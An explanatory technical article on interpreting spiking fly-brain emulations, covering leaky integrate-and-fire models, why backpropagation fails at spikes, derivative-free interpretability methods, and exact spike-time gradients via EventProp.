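# Interpreting spiking brain emulations without gradient-based attribution

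## Spiking brain emulations and why derivatives matter for reading them

A brain emulation is a computer model meant to reproduce the internal causal dynamics of a particular brain at a chosen level of detail. It usually starts from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. The largest such models so far, all of flies, use simple artificial neurons that exchange spikes, the brief all-or-nothing pulses with which most real neurons signal. Many of the standard tools for explaining the behavior of artificial neural networks are hard to apply to these models because the tools compute derivatives, and a spike is a jump, where the derivative is undefined.

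### What counts as an emulation, and why people want one

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any means, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causal dynamics. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there is none.

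How much detail the dynamics must include is an open question. Zanichelli and colleagues use a scale for neurons that runs from units with only a firing rate, through single-point neurons that spike, to neurons divided into compartments. They call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons. They also treat whether a model is an emulation separately from how accurate it is, so an inaccurate model can still count as an emulation.

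Realistic behaviour does not settle either question. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's 302-neuron connectome to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to turn the worm's motor-neuron activity into leg commands. The hybrid walked much as real flies do. They call it biologically meaningless, because all the learning happened in the artificial network and a randomly wired network could have replaced the worm connectome. Checking whether a model produces walking by the same mechanisms as the animal requires examining the model's internal workings.

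One motive for building emulations is AI safety. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the hope that AI with an architecture like the human brain's would be easier to align with human values. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) compared the safety of AI designed from scratch, AI loosely based on the brain, and whole brain emulation, and thought it would be good to reach emulation before AI designed from scratch. An emulated person would start out with the human values that a designed system has to get from its training.

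The other half of the hope is that emulations can be inspected. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, their unique advantage is that they combine the manipulability of a computer model with the biological realism of a nervous system. No instrument records every neuron of a living human brain, but a computer running an emulation holds every voltage in memory. Its operator can pause it, save its state, switch off one neuron and run the same second again. Sceptics doubt both halves, arguing that researchers can already see far more of the inside of a language model than of any brain, and that a slightly wrong emulation might not share the original's character at all, since common drugs change how people think and feel.

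A complete set of numbers also does not explain the model's behavior by itself. A fly model with 172,433 neurons that advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds produces about 1.7 billion voltage readings per simulated second. Attribution methods reduce these to a score for each input, neuron or connection, which measures how much it contributed to a target quantity. The investigator chooses the target, a single number such as a motor neuron's spike count in some time window.

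### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

A real neuron keeps a voltage across its membrane. Input from other neurons pushes the voltage up or down, and when it crosses a threshold the neuron emits a spike and the voltage falls back. The leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron keeps these features and drops nearly everything else. Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, write it in discrete time, as a rule for getting from one time step to the next. With all connections gathered into one sum, the rule for neuron *i* is:

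$$I_i(t+1) = \alpha\, I_i(t) + \sum_j w_{ij}\, S_j(t)$$

$$U_i(t+1) = \beta\, U_i(t) + I_i(t) - \vartheta\, S_i(t)$$

$$S_i(t) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ U_i(t) \ge \vartheta, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here *t* counts time steps. $I_i$ is the synaptic current, the input that has arrived and not yet faded. $U_i$ is the membrane voltage, measured from a resting value of zero, and $\vartheta$ is the threshold. $S_i(t)$ is 1 if neuron *i* spikes at step *t* and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, and is negative if the connection is inhibitory. The factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$, both between 0 and 1, are the fractions of the current and the voltage that remain after each step. They equal $\exp(-\Delta t/\tau_{syn})$ and $\exp(-\Delta t/\tau_{mem})$, where $\Delta t$ is the length of a step and $\tau_{syn}$ and $\tau_{mem}$ are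 the synaptic and membrane time constants. The last term of the second line is the reset, which subtracts $\vartheta$ from the voltage after a spike.

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) give every neuron in their fly brain model a resting voltage of −52 millivolts (mV), a threshold of −45 mV, a membrane time constant of 20 milliseconds and a synaptic time constant of 5 milliseconds. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, $\beta$ is about 0.995 and $\alpha$ about 0.980. Their model also delays each spike's effect on the next neuron by 1.8 milliseconds, resets the voltage straight to rest after a spike, and prevents the neuron from firing again for 2.2 milliseconds.

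Suppose one neuron in this model connects to a resting neuron through 100 synapses. Each synapse adds 0.275 mV to the synaptic variable, and a single incoming spike raises the receiving neuron's voltage by at most about 4.3 mV. The neuron needs a rise of 7 mV to fire. With 110 synapses the rise is about 4.8 mV, and the neuron still doesn't fire. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) gives roughly 160 synapses as the number needed for neurons with the same parameters. At that point the receiving neuron's output jumps from no spike to one.

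### Derivatives and the backward pass

A derivative measures sensitivity, which is the change in one quantity per unit of change in another when the change is very small. In the example above, the derivative of the output spike count with respect to the strength of the connection is zero at both 100 and 110 synapses, and it is undefined at the jump.

Most artificial networks consist of operations that do have usable derivatives, and an algorithm called backpropagation uses them. The computer first runs the network forward and stores the intermediate results. It then starts at the output, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1, and works backwards. For each earlier quantity, it takes every quantity that the earlier one feeds into directly, multiplies the derivative already found for that later quantity by the derivative of the step between them, and adds up the products. By the time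 it reaches the inputs, it has the derivative of the output with respect to every quantity in the network.

*Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) works through the example $y = \ln x_1 + x_1 x_2 - \sin x_2$ at $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 5$. One backward pass gives both derivatives, 5.5 for $x_1$ and about 1.72 for $x_2$, so raising $x_1$ by 0.01 raises $y$ by about 0.055. This saves little computation with two inputs but much more with many, because the forward run and backward pass together typically take two to three times the operations of the forward run alone, and always less than six times, however many inputs there are.

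Without backpropagation, the obvious way to estimate derivatives is to change each parameter slightly in turn and rerun the model. This takes P+1 runs for P parameters (*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, 2025). The fly model of Minnick and colleagues has 11.75 million connections, so scoring them all this way would take 11.75 million runs. A backward pass, if one worked, would take about as much computation as a handful of runs, but it would need more memory because the computer must store every neuron's state at every time step until the pass has used it.

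In a spiking network, the backward pass fails at the third line of the LIF rule. Each neuron on a path contributes one factor to the product, the sensitivity of its output to its voltage. For a spiking neuron, as Neftci and colleagues note, this factor is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is ill defined. A single zero factor makes the whole path's product zero. The problem is confined to that step, because a stronger connection does raise the voltage smoothly, but neurons pass only spikes to one another. Plain backpropagation from a motor neuron's spike count in the fly brain would therefore return zero for every connection, even those the motor neuron needs in order to fire.

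Gygax and Zenke (2024), in *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks*, list three ways around this problem for networks with hidden layers: make the neuron itself smooth, use the timing of existing spikes (which does have a derivative), or replace the missing derivative with a smooth substitute called a surrogate gradient. Engineers developed these methods mainly to train spiking networks. A surrogate gradient that is good enough for training could still give misleading scores when used to explain an existing network.

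### What exists in 2026

Most current work builds on the model by Shiu and colleagues. It has 127,400 LIF neurons, wired according to FlyWire, a connectome of the adult fly brain, with each neuron excitatory or inhibitory according to its predicted neurotransmitter. The model is untrained and has one free parameter, the strength of a single synapse. Shiu and colleagues set it so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons made a motor neuron of the proboscis, the fly's feeding organ, fire at about 80% of its maximum. Of the 164 predictions they could check by experiment, 91% held up. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) calls it a genuine whole-brain spiking model, but notes that the nervous system is compact and the neurons highly simplified. The model also leaves out neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole circuits respond) and direct electrical contacts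 between neurons. Every neuron is silent until something drives it, so inhibiting an inactive neuron has no effect.

More recent versions are somewhat larger. The whole-brain model in *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (2026) has 138,639 neurons, and about 139,000 is now a reasonable estimate for the fly brain. Engineers have also run models of the fly brain on specialized hardware. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) used chips designed for spiking networks, and *FPGAFly* (2026) fitted a connectome of 166,700 neurons onto a single reprogrammable chip.

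Minnick and colleagues added the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, which contains the motor neurons of the legs. The connectome labels 6,404 of their network's 172,433 units as non-neuronal, mostly glia, and these have almost none of the synapses. They kept every parameter from Shiu and colleagues and placed the network in a simulated body, where it steered round obstacles to 95% of the odour sources. Two hand-written rules connect the network to the body. One computes the direction of each turn from the difference in odour between left and right, while the network determines how strongly the fly is drawn to the odour. Some of the network's internal activity is very different from a real fly's. An odour activates 68% of its Kenyon cells, neurons of the fly's learning centre, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly.

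The fly emulation that drew the most public attention came from a company, Eon Systems. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 neurons, again built on the work of Shiu and colleagues, whose virtual body walks to food, stops to groom and eats. The company acknowledges that the neurons are simplified, that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, and that the model covers only a handful of behaviours. A small number of the more than 1,000 neurons that run from brain to nerve cord control the body, through a mapping that the team chose by hand, and controllers trained to imitate real flies produce the walking. The team calls activity in the visual system "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does. Eon Systems also warns against reading the result as proof that wiring alone yields the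 fly's whole range of behaviour.

No emulation of a human brain exists. Some groups have run simulations approaching human scale as feasibility tests, but these used simplified neurons and did not reproduce the wiring of any actual person. As of September 2025, the largest piece of human brain mapped at the resolution of single synapses was about one cubic millimetre, and proofreaders had finished 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

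### The argument against easy inspection

The hope that emulated minds would be easy to inspect faces an argument with three premises:

- Premise 1: The most efficient tools for tracing an output back to its causes need derivatives.
- Premise 2: A spiking emulation has no useful derivatives.
- Premise 3: The substitutes are too costly or too unreliable at the size of a human brain.
- Conclusion: An emulated brain would be harder to interpret than an artificial network.

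Premise 1 follows from the arithmetic of the backward pass, and it can be true even if many good tools never take a derivative. Premise 2 would be false without the word "useful", because spike times do have derivatives. Premise 3 is the most vulnerable, since a single good substitute would refute it. The candidates are surrogate gradients, differentiable models trained to imitate the emulation, and experiments that change something in the emulation and run it again. Premise 3 is also about a brain of some 86 billion neurons, and the fly models that could supply evidence are about half a million times smaller.

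Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion holds only if nothing else about an emulation makes up for the loss. This is open to doubt because many neurons in the fly models belong to named cell types that biologists have studied in living animals, whereas units in an artificial network come without labels. When the motor neuron MN9 fires in the model, for example, an investigator already knows that it lifts part of the proboscis. It is unclear whether such labels would help as much in a human brain, where one behaviour may involve millions of neurons.

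## Which interpretability methods need derivatives and which do not

Premise 1 is a claim about efficiency, so testing it means finding out which methods differentiate the studied model and whether the others can do the same job as efficiently. The usual classifications don't settle this. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) separates observation-based methods, which examine a network without changing it, from intervention-based methods, which alter the network or its inputs. It puts both gradients (derivatives with respect to many quantities at once) and recorded activity in the first group, even though any spiking emulation provides recorded activity and its gradients are mostly useless.

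Training also causes confusion, because many tools contain a part that engineers fit to data with gradient descent, which uses derivatives to reduce an error step by step. Often this training needs derivatives only of the tool, and the studied model just supplies the data, so the tool works as well on a spiking network as on any other.

### Methods that differentiate the model

A saliency map scores each input by the derivative of the target quantity with respect to that input. For a target $F$ and inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the score is:

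$$s_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

Researchers can apply the same idea to an inner layer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) differentiated the activity of an image classifier's sixth layer with respect to the input picture. The classifier had learned to recognise sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's energy at each frequency and moment. The highest scores fell on distinct moments at middle and high frequencies, where a small change to the picture would alter the layer's activity most.

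A saliency score measures only the effect of small changes, so it can be zero for an input that matters a great deal. Suppose a unit outputs the sum of its inputs, capped at 4, so that $F = \min(x_1 + x_2,\, 4)$, and let $x_1 = 6$ and $x_2 = 2$. The sum is 8, so a small change to either input leaves the output at 4, and both scores are zero. Yet removing both inputs would reduce the output from 4 to 0.

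Integrated gradients deals with this by adding up derivatives along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$, often all zeros, to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + a\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, da$$

The variable $a$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In practice a program approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path, each with its own forward run and backward pass. For the unit with a ceiling and a baseline of zero, the derivative is 1 until the total input reaches 4, halfway along the path, and 0 after that. Each integral is therefore 0.5, and the scores are 6 × 0.5 = 3 and 2 × 0.5 = 1. They add up to 4, the whole change in the output. This property is called completeness:

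$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

It holds because the derivatives, each multiplied by how fast its input changes, sum to the rate at which $F$ changes along the path, and adding up that rate over the whole path gives the total change. The argument fails if $F$ jumps. Suppose the unit instead outputs 1 when $x_1 + x_2 \ge 4$ and 0 otherwise, as a spiking neuron does at its threshold. The derivative is then zero everywhere on the path except at the halfway point, where it is undefined. Both scores are therefore zero, even though the output changes from 0 to 1. A surrogate gradient would make the scores nonzero, but they would no longer have to add up to the change. Cirillo and colleagues describe integrated gradients as applicable to networks with any components, which is too broad when those components include spiking neurons.

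These two methods usually score inputs. To find out which internal parts matter, researchers often use activation patching, which overwrites one component's activity with its activity from another run. Cirillo and colleagues ran their classifier on the sound of rain, but replaced one module's output with the output that module had produced for a vacuum cleaner. Patching the first module raised the logit for "vacuum cleaner" (the raw score the classifier uses to decide) from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the classifier's answer. Patching the second or third module alone also changed the answer.

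Activation patching needs no derivative, but it does need a new run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the results together. If $h_c$ is the activity of component $c$ in the run under study and $\tilde h_c$ is its activity in the other run, the estimated effect of the swap is:

$$\Delta F_c \approx \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_c} \cdot \big(\tilde h_c - h_c\big)$$

Here the derivative converts a change in the component's activity into a change in the target, as if the two were linearly related. Two forward runs give the activities of every component, and one backward pass gives the derivatives. The estimate can be badly wrong when the swap is large. For the unit with a ceiling, changing $x_1$ from 6 to 0 lowers the output from 4 to 2, but the estimated effect is zero because the unit starts saturated. In a spiking network, the estimate is zero for any component that can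 affect the target only through other neurons' spikes.

An attribution graph shows how components affect one another on the way to the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models. The nodes are mostly features, patterns of activity that tend to have a recognisable meaning, and each edge measures how much one feature contributes directly to another's input. To build the graph, the investigators start with a replacement model, in which trained substitutes made of features imitate parts of the original network with some error. They then fix certain other parts at their values from the original run, including the attention patterns that govern how much each word position draws on the others. The input to every feature is then a weighted sum of the activities of earlier features.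 A backward pass from one feature gives all the weights for its input, and multiplying each weight by the earlier feature's activity gives the edge.

Direct edges of this kind are easy to get in a leaky integrate-and-fire network, even without a backward pass. With the recorded spikes held fixed, the update rule makes each voltage a sum of contributions from incoming spikes and past resets. Suppose that, with the fly model's parameters, neuron A connects to neuron C through 100 synapses and neuron B connects to C through 80. If A and B each send one spike and the two arrive together, A contributes about 4.3 mV and B about 3.5 mV, which together exceed the 7 mV that C needs to fire. The edges are unequal, but removing either spike would keep C from firing. Tracing an influence through C to the next neuron requires the derivative of C's spike with respect to its voltage, which a spiking model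 lacks.

### Methods that need only recordings or new runs

Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures what changes. Cirillo and colleagues list three replacements for the component's activity: zero, its average over a dataset, or its value for a different input, which is called activation patching. All three can work on a spiking emulation. Setting the activity to zero silences the neuron. Using the average is harder, because the average of a string of ones and zeros is a fraction and a neuron cannot send a fraction of a spike. The investigator would have to supply artificial spikes at the neuron's average rate. For activation patching, the computer replays the spikes that the neuron sent in another run. The score is always the difference between two simulations, so the method works even though the model has jumps.

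A linear probe tests whether recorded activity contains a particular piece of information. Suppose an emulated fly smells an odour from the left or the right in several hundred trials, and the computer records each neuron's spike count $r_k$. The probe estimates the probability that the odour came from the left as:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-\sum_k w_k r_k - b\big)}$$

Fitting adjusts the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b$ until the estimates match the known sides, and the investigator then measures accuracy on trials left out of the fitting. The only derivatives involved are with respect to the probe's own weights. High accuracy means that the information is present in the activity, but not necessarily that the rest of the brain uses it.

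Sparse autoencoders are for cases where the investigator doesn't know in advance what to look for. Single units in artificial networks often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder re-describes the activity $x$ with a larger number of features $z$, only a few of which are active at once:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\, x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat x = W_{dec}\, z + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the two matrices and the constants to minimise $\|x - \hat x\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction $\hat x$, and the second penalises feature activity, which keeps most features at zero. For a spiking emulation, $x$ could hold spike counts or smoothed spike trains, and training would not differentiate the emulation. Cirillo and colleagues warn that a given concept is not guaranteed to appear among the features.

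Representational comparison works with whole patterns of activity. An investigator might present 20 odours to the emulation, record the pattern for each, and compute how much the patterns in each of the 190 possible pairs differ, for instance as one minus their correlation. Recordings from a living fly smelling the same odours give a second list of 190 differences, and the correlation between the two lists measures how closely the emulation matches the fly in which odours produce similar activity. The method doesn't require matching neurons one to one, so it is useful for checking an emulation against an animal, but it can't identify which neurons caused a behaviour.

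Neuroscientists already use many methods that don't need derivatives, because they can't run backpropagation through a living brain. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) argues that people who study artificial networks should borrow methods from brain research, including decoding models (such as linear probes), causal manipulation and analysis of the geometry of population activity. These methods should work even better on an emulation, which is far easier to record and rerun than a living brain.

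### Tools that turn activity into words

Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted toward work that can help AI safety soon, including monitoring that inspects a model's activity directly. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), one reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic has developed at least two tools that express internal activity in words: the Jacobian lens, which needs derivatives of the studied model, and natural language autoencoders, which do not.

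The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), estimates which words a pattern of activity disposes the model to produce, now or later in the text. Its central quantity is an average derivative:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activity at layer $\ell$ and word position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final layer's activity at the same or a later position. The average covers all such pairs of positions in a thousand prompts. Multiplying a pattern of activity by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's normal output step scores every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Only building $J_\ell$ requires backward passes. Derivatives can cause problems even in models without spikes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates*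 that the gradients at some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. They got better readings by sorting the activity into clusters, computing a separate $J_\ell$ for each, and mostly discarding the clusters that gave poor readings.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to write a text description of a pattern of activity and another to reconstruct the pattern from that description alone. Training rewards the describing model when the reconstruction is close. It updates only these two models, and the studied model only supplies recorded activity. The trained pairs recover 60 to 80% of the variation in the activity.

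Their descriptions contain invented details, though these usually fit the general theme. To test whether a description captured something the model used, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took one that suggested Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the text to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activity, and shifted the model's activity along the difference between the two. This worked about half the time.

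Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which compares a model's activations to neural activity in the human brain, describes a method that could work on an emulation without derivatives, but its training would be hard to start. The method trains two models that begin as copies of the studied model, so they can already read and write. Researchers then train them on pairs of activity patterns and summaries of the text that produced them. A copy of a fly brain can't write, so the model that writes the descriptions would have to come from elsewhere, and someone would need to pair many recordings with written accounts of what the fly was sensing or doing. An emulated human could in principle describe their own experience, but researchers would still need a separate model that could learn to map billions of spike trains to those descriptions.

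### What a backward pass adds

An investigator without derivatives can still test what a particular neuron causes by silencing it and rerunning the emulation. The result is better evidence than a derivative because it shows the effect of an actual change. Choosing which neurons to test is harder. If the largest fly model were differentiable, attribution patching could score all 172,433 of its units after two forward runs and one backward pass, and the investigator could then silence the hundred with the highest scores to check them. With silencing alone, producing that initial list would take a run for every unit.

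Recordings narrow the search with less effort, but they can single out the wrong neurons. For example, a neuron might receive the same input as a motor neuron but have no outgoing connections. It fires whenever the motor neuron does, so a probe that predicts the motor neuron's activity could give it a large weight, even though silencing it would not affect the motor neuron. In a differentiable network, a backward pass would give such a unit a score of exactly zero, because no path leads from it to the target.

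A backward pass also misses some causal effects, such as when a unit is saturated and both its inputs score zero. Even so, premise 1 seems right in a limited form. Most of these methods, including the most direct causal tests, work on spiking networks. But among the standard methods, only those that use a backward pass can give every component a causal score with an amount of compute that barely grows with the number of components.

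### Choosing the target quantity

A classifier computes a logit for each possible answer, so the obvious target quantities are a single logit or the difference between two. A brain has no such labelled outputs, so the investigator must choose a target. It could be a motor neuron's spike count, the angle through which the simulated body turns, or the output of a decoder trained to read the animal's choice from its neural activity.

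The choice can reverse the answer. Suppose a fly has one motor neuron for its left legs and one for its right. Neuron A excites both equally and neuron B excites only the left one. An investigator silences A and B in turn and counts spikes:

| Run | Left | Right | Left plus right | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing silenced | 14 | 10 | 24 | 4 |
| A silenced | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B silenced | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

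If the target is the total number of spikes, silencing A lowers it by 20 and silencing B lowers it by 4, so A looks five times as important. If the target is the difference between the sides, silencing A has no effect and silencing B eliminates it. Both results are correct, because the total measures how strongly the fly drives its legs and the difference measures how sharply it turns. The time window also matters. If B became active only in the second half of the run, silencing it would not change either measure over the first half.

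A decoder makes the choice less arbitrary in one way, because it can be fitted to behaviour that people care about. But the scores then depend partly on the decoder's weights. In an extreme case, where a worm connectome walked in a fly's body, all the learning happened in the trained network between brain and body.

For complex behaviour, it may be unclear what to measure. In discussing deception, He et al. ask how to define lying formally for an AI system. An investigator who wanted to know which neurons made an emulated person lie would face the same question before computing a score by any method.

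In a spiking model, whether a useful derivative exists also depends on the quantity being explained. A spike count has no useful derivative, but the time of a spike usually does, as long as the spike neither appears nor vanishes.

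## Where a spiking model has an exact derivative

Whether a spiking emulation lacks useful derivatives (premise 2) depends partly on how much the derivatives of spike times can explain. It also depends on the neuron model, because some detailed models have no jump.

### Spikes, spike counts and spike times

Consider a LIF neuron that starts at rest and receives a constant current $I$. Its voltage rises towards $I$:

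$$V(t) = I\,\big(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\big)$$

Let the threshold be 1 and the time constant $\tau$ be 10 milliseconds (ms). With a current of 1.5, the neuron reaches the threshold after 10.99 ms, resets to zero and starts again, so it fires nine times in 100 ms.

In any one time step, the neuron's output is 0 or 1, so its derivative is zero except at a jump. The spike count over the whole run also has a zero derivative between jumps, since it is nine for every current from about 1.49 to 1.58 and then jumps to ten. But the spike times keep changing within that range. Raising the current from 1.5 to 1.55 brings the ninth spike forward from 98.9 to 93.2 ms.

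### The derivative of a spike's time

At the moment of a spike, $t^*$, the voltage equals the threshold. If $w$ is any parameter of the model, such as a connection strength, then:

$$V(t^*, w) = \vartheta$$

When $w$ changes slightly and the spike survives, $t^*$ has to shift so that this equation still holds. Differentiating both sides with respect to $w$ gives the size of the shift:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial w} + \dot V\,\frac{dt^*}{dw} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{dt^*}{dw} = -\frac{1}{\dot V}\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial w}$$

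Here $\dot V$ is the slope of the voltage just before the spike. The implicit function theorem guarantees that $t^*$ is a differentiable function of $w$ as long as this slope is not zero. A small increase in voltage makes the spike only slightly earlier if the voltage is climbing steeply, but much earlier if it is climbing slowly. Wunderlich and Pehle (2021), in *Event-based backpropagation can compute exact gradients for spiking neural networks*, stress that the relation involves no approximation. The relation fails only at the critical parameter values where a spike appears or disappears.

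For the constant current, $\partial V/\partial I$ at the spike is $1/I$ and the slope is $(I-1)/\tau$, so:

$$t^* = \tau \ln\frac{I}{I-1}, \qquad \frac{dt^*}{dI} = -\frac{\tau}{I(I-1)}$$

At a current of 1.5, the first spike comes at 10.99 ms and the derivative is −13.3 ms per unit of current. Raising the current by 0.1 should make the spike come 1.33 ms earlier, and the true shift is 1.18 ms. At a current of 1.01, the spike comes at 46.2 ms and the derivative is about −990 ms per unit of current. Lowering the current by 0.02, to 0.99, should then delay the spike by about 20 ms. But the voltage never reaches the threshold at a current of 1 or below, so there is no spike time to differentiate.

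These formulas assume continuous time. A simulation with fixed steps can place spikes only on its time grid, and *Bullet Trains* (2026) shows that with 1 ms steps, the simulated spike time differs from the true one at nearly every connection strength. The fly models use 0.1 ms steps, so their spike times also move in small jumps. An exact derivative for such a model is a derivative of the continuous equations that the simulation approximates.

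### Why a neuron fired at all

Under a constant current, a weakening spike gets later and later before it disappears. A brief input behaves differently. In the fly brain model of Shiu and colleagues, suppose a resting neuron receives a single incoming spike through some number of synapses. The model's equations give these times, measured from the arrival of the input:

| Synapses | Time of the output spike | Change in that time per added synapse |
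|---|---|---|
| 161 | no spike | none |
| 162 | 8.6 ms | −0.86 ms |
| 170 | 6.5 ms | −0.14 ms |
| 200 | 4.3 ms | −0.043 ms |

With 161 synapses, the voltage peaks just below the threshold. Adding one more produces a spike in the middle of the run, early enough to set off further spikes elsewhere. The derivative at 162 synapses predicts that removing one would delay the spike by 0.86 ms, but the spike would actually disappear.

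A spike-time derivative therefore explains when a neuron fired, given that it fired. Explaining why the motor neuron MN9 fired at all requires a comparison with a run in which it stayed silent, but the derivative compares only runs that contain the same spikes. If inhibition kept a neuron silent throughout, the derivative cannot attribute its silence to the inhibition. Integrated gradients has the same problem. On a straight path from no current to a current of 1.5, the neuron is silent for the first two thirds, so that part of the path contributes nothing to the integral.

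A very large derivative suggests that a spike is close to vanishing, but a small one doesn't guarantee that the spike will persist. Klos and Memmesheimer (2023), in *Smooth Exact Gradient Descent Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, describe a LIF neuron that receives an excitatory input and then an inhibitory one. The spike is unaffected if the inhibition arrives just after the neuron fires, but inhibition just before that point turns the voltage downwards and prevents the spike, even though the voltage may have been climbing steeply.

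One exact derivative does bear on whether a neuron fires, and it is the derivative of a critical threshold, the threshold value at which a LIF neuron would lose one of its spikes. Wunderlich and Pehle point to earlier work on these thresholds. With 200 synapses, the neuron in the fly example would still fire at any threshold up to 8.66 millivolts (mV) above rest. Its actual threshold is 7 mV, which leaves a margin of 1.66 mV. Each synapse contributes 0.043 mV to that margin, so the neuron can lose 38 synapses and still fire, which agrees with the table. The calculation is this simple because it involves only one neuron. When the inputs come from other neurons that might themselves gain or lose spikes, the margin can jump too.

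### EventProp

Scoring every connection in a network requires carrying spike-time derivatives backwards through many neurons at once. Wunderlich and Pehle's EventProp algorithm does this in two passes for LIF networks with any pattern of connections.

The forward pass is an ordinary simulation that records, at each spike, the time, which neuron fired and its synaptic current. The voltage at a spike always equals the threshold, so the current is enough to compute the slope $\dot V$.

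The backward pass starts at the end of the run and moves towards the beginning. Each neuron now has two new variables, $\lambda_V$ and $\lambda_I$, both zero at the start of this pass. They measure how strongly the target quantity $F$ would respond to a small nudge at that moment. Adding one unit to the neuron's voltage would change $F$ by $-\tau_{mem}\lambda_V$, and adding one unit to its synaptic current would change $F$ by $-\tau_{syn}\lambda_I$. If $F$ depends only on spike times, the variables obey these equations between spikes, where the prime is the rate of change as time runs backwards:

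$$\tau_{mem}\,\lambda_V' = -\lambda_V, \qquad \tau_{syn}\,\lambda_I' = -\lambda_I + \lambda_V$$

When the pass reaches a stored spike, fired by neuron $n$ at time $t_k$, it replaces that neuron's $\lambda_V$ with:

$$\frac{\dot V_n^+}{\dot V_n^-}\,\lambda_{V,n} + \frac{1}{\tau_{mem}\dot V_n^-}\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial t_k} + \sum_m w_{mn}\,\big(\lambda_{V,m} - \lambda_{I,m}\big)\right]$$

The signs − and + mark the slope just before and just after the reset. The first term in the bracket is the direct effect of this spike's time on the target. The sum collects the indirect effects through every neuron $m$ that receives the spike. Dividing by the slope converts a shift in time into a shift in voltage, as in the formula for a single neuron. At the end, the derivative for the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ is a sum over the spikes that $j$ sent:

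$$\frac{dF}{dw_{ij}} = -\tau_{syn} \sum_{\text{spikes of } j} \lambda_{I,i}$$

*Efficient Event-based Delay Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Mészáros, Knight and Nowotny, 2025) explains the procedure as assigning blame. A connection can influence the outcome only when a spike crosses it, so the algorithm reads the receiving neuron's share of the blame at exactly those moments.

The fly neuron with 200 synapses provides a check. Let $F$ be the time of its output spike, when the voltage is rising at 0.82 mV per millisecond. At that spike, $\lambda_V$ jumps from 0 to 1/(20 × 0.82), or 0.061. When the backward pass reaches the arrival of the input, 4.3 ms earlier, $\lambda_I$ has grown to 0.031. Multiplying by −5 ms gives −0.155 ms for each millivolt of connection strength. Each synapse adds 0.275 mV, so the result is −0.043 ms per synapse, which matches the table.

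Wunderlich and Pehle tested EventProp on two neurons in a chain. The first received 100 random spike trains and sent its own spikes to the second through one connection. They used EventProp to compute derivatives of the sum of the second neuron's spike times, then compared them with central differences, which come from rerunning the model with a weight slightly raised and slightly lowered. The two methods agreed to within one part in ten million.

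The backward pass takes roughly as much computation as the forward pass, and the stored data grow with the number of spikes, not time steps. For questions about timing, EventProp gives LIF models the efficient tool that premise 1 is about. The original equations leave out some features of real emulations, but these look manageable. Mészáros and colleagues extended the method to connections with delays, such as the 1.8 ms delay in the fly model, and Wunderlich and Pehle expect that it can also be extended to refractory periods and neurons with several compartments.

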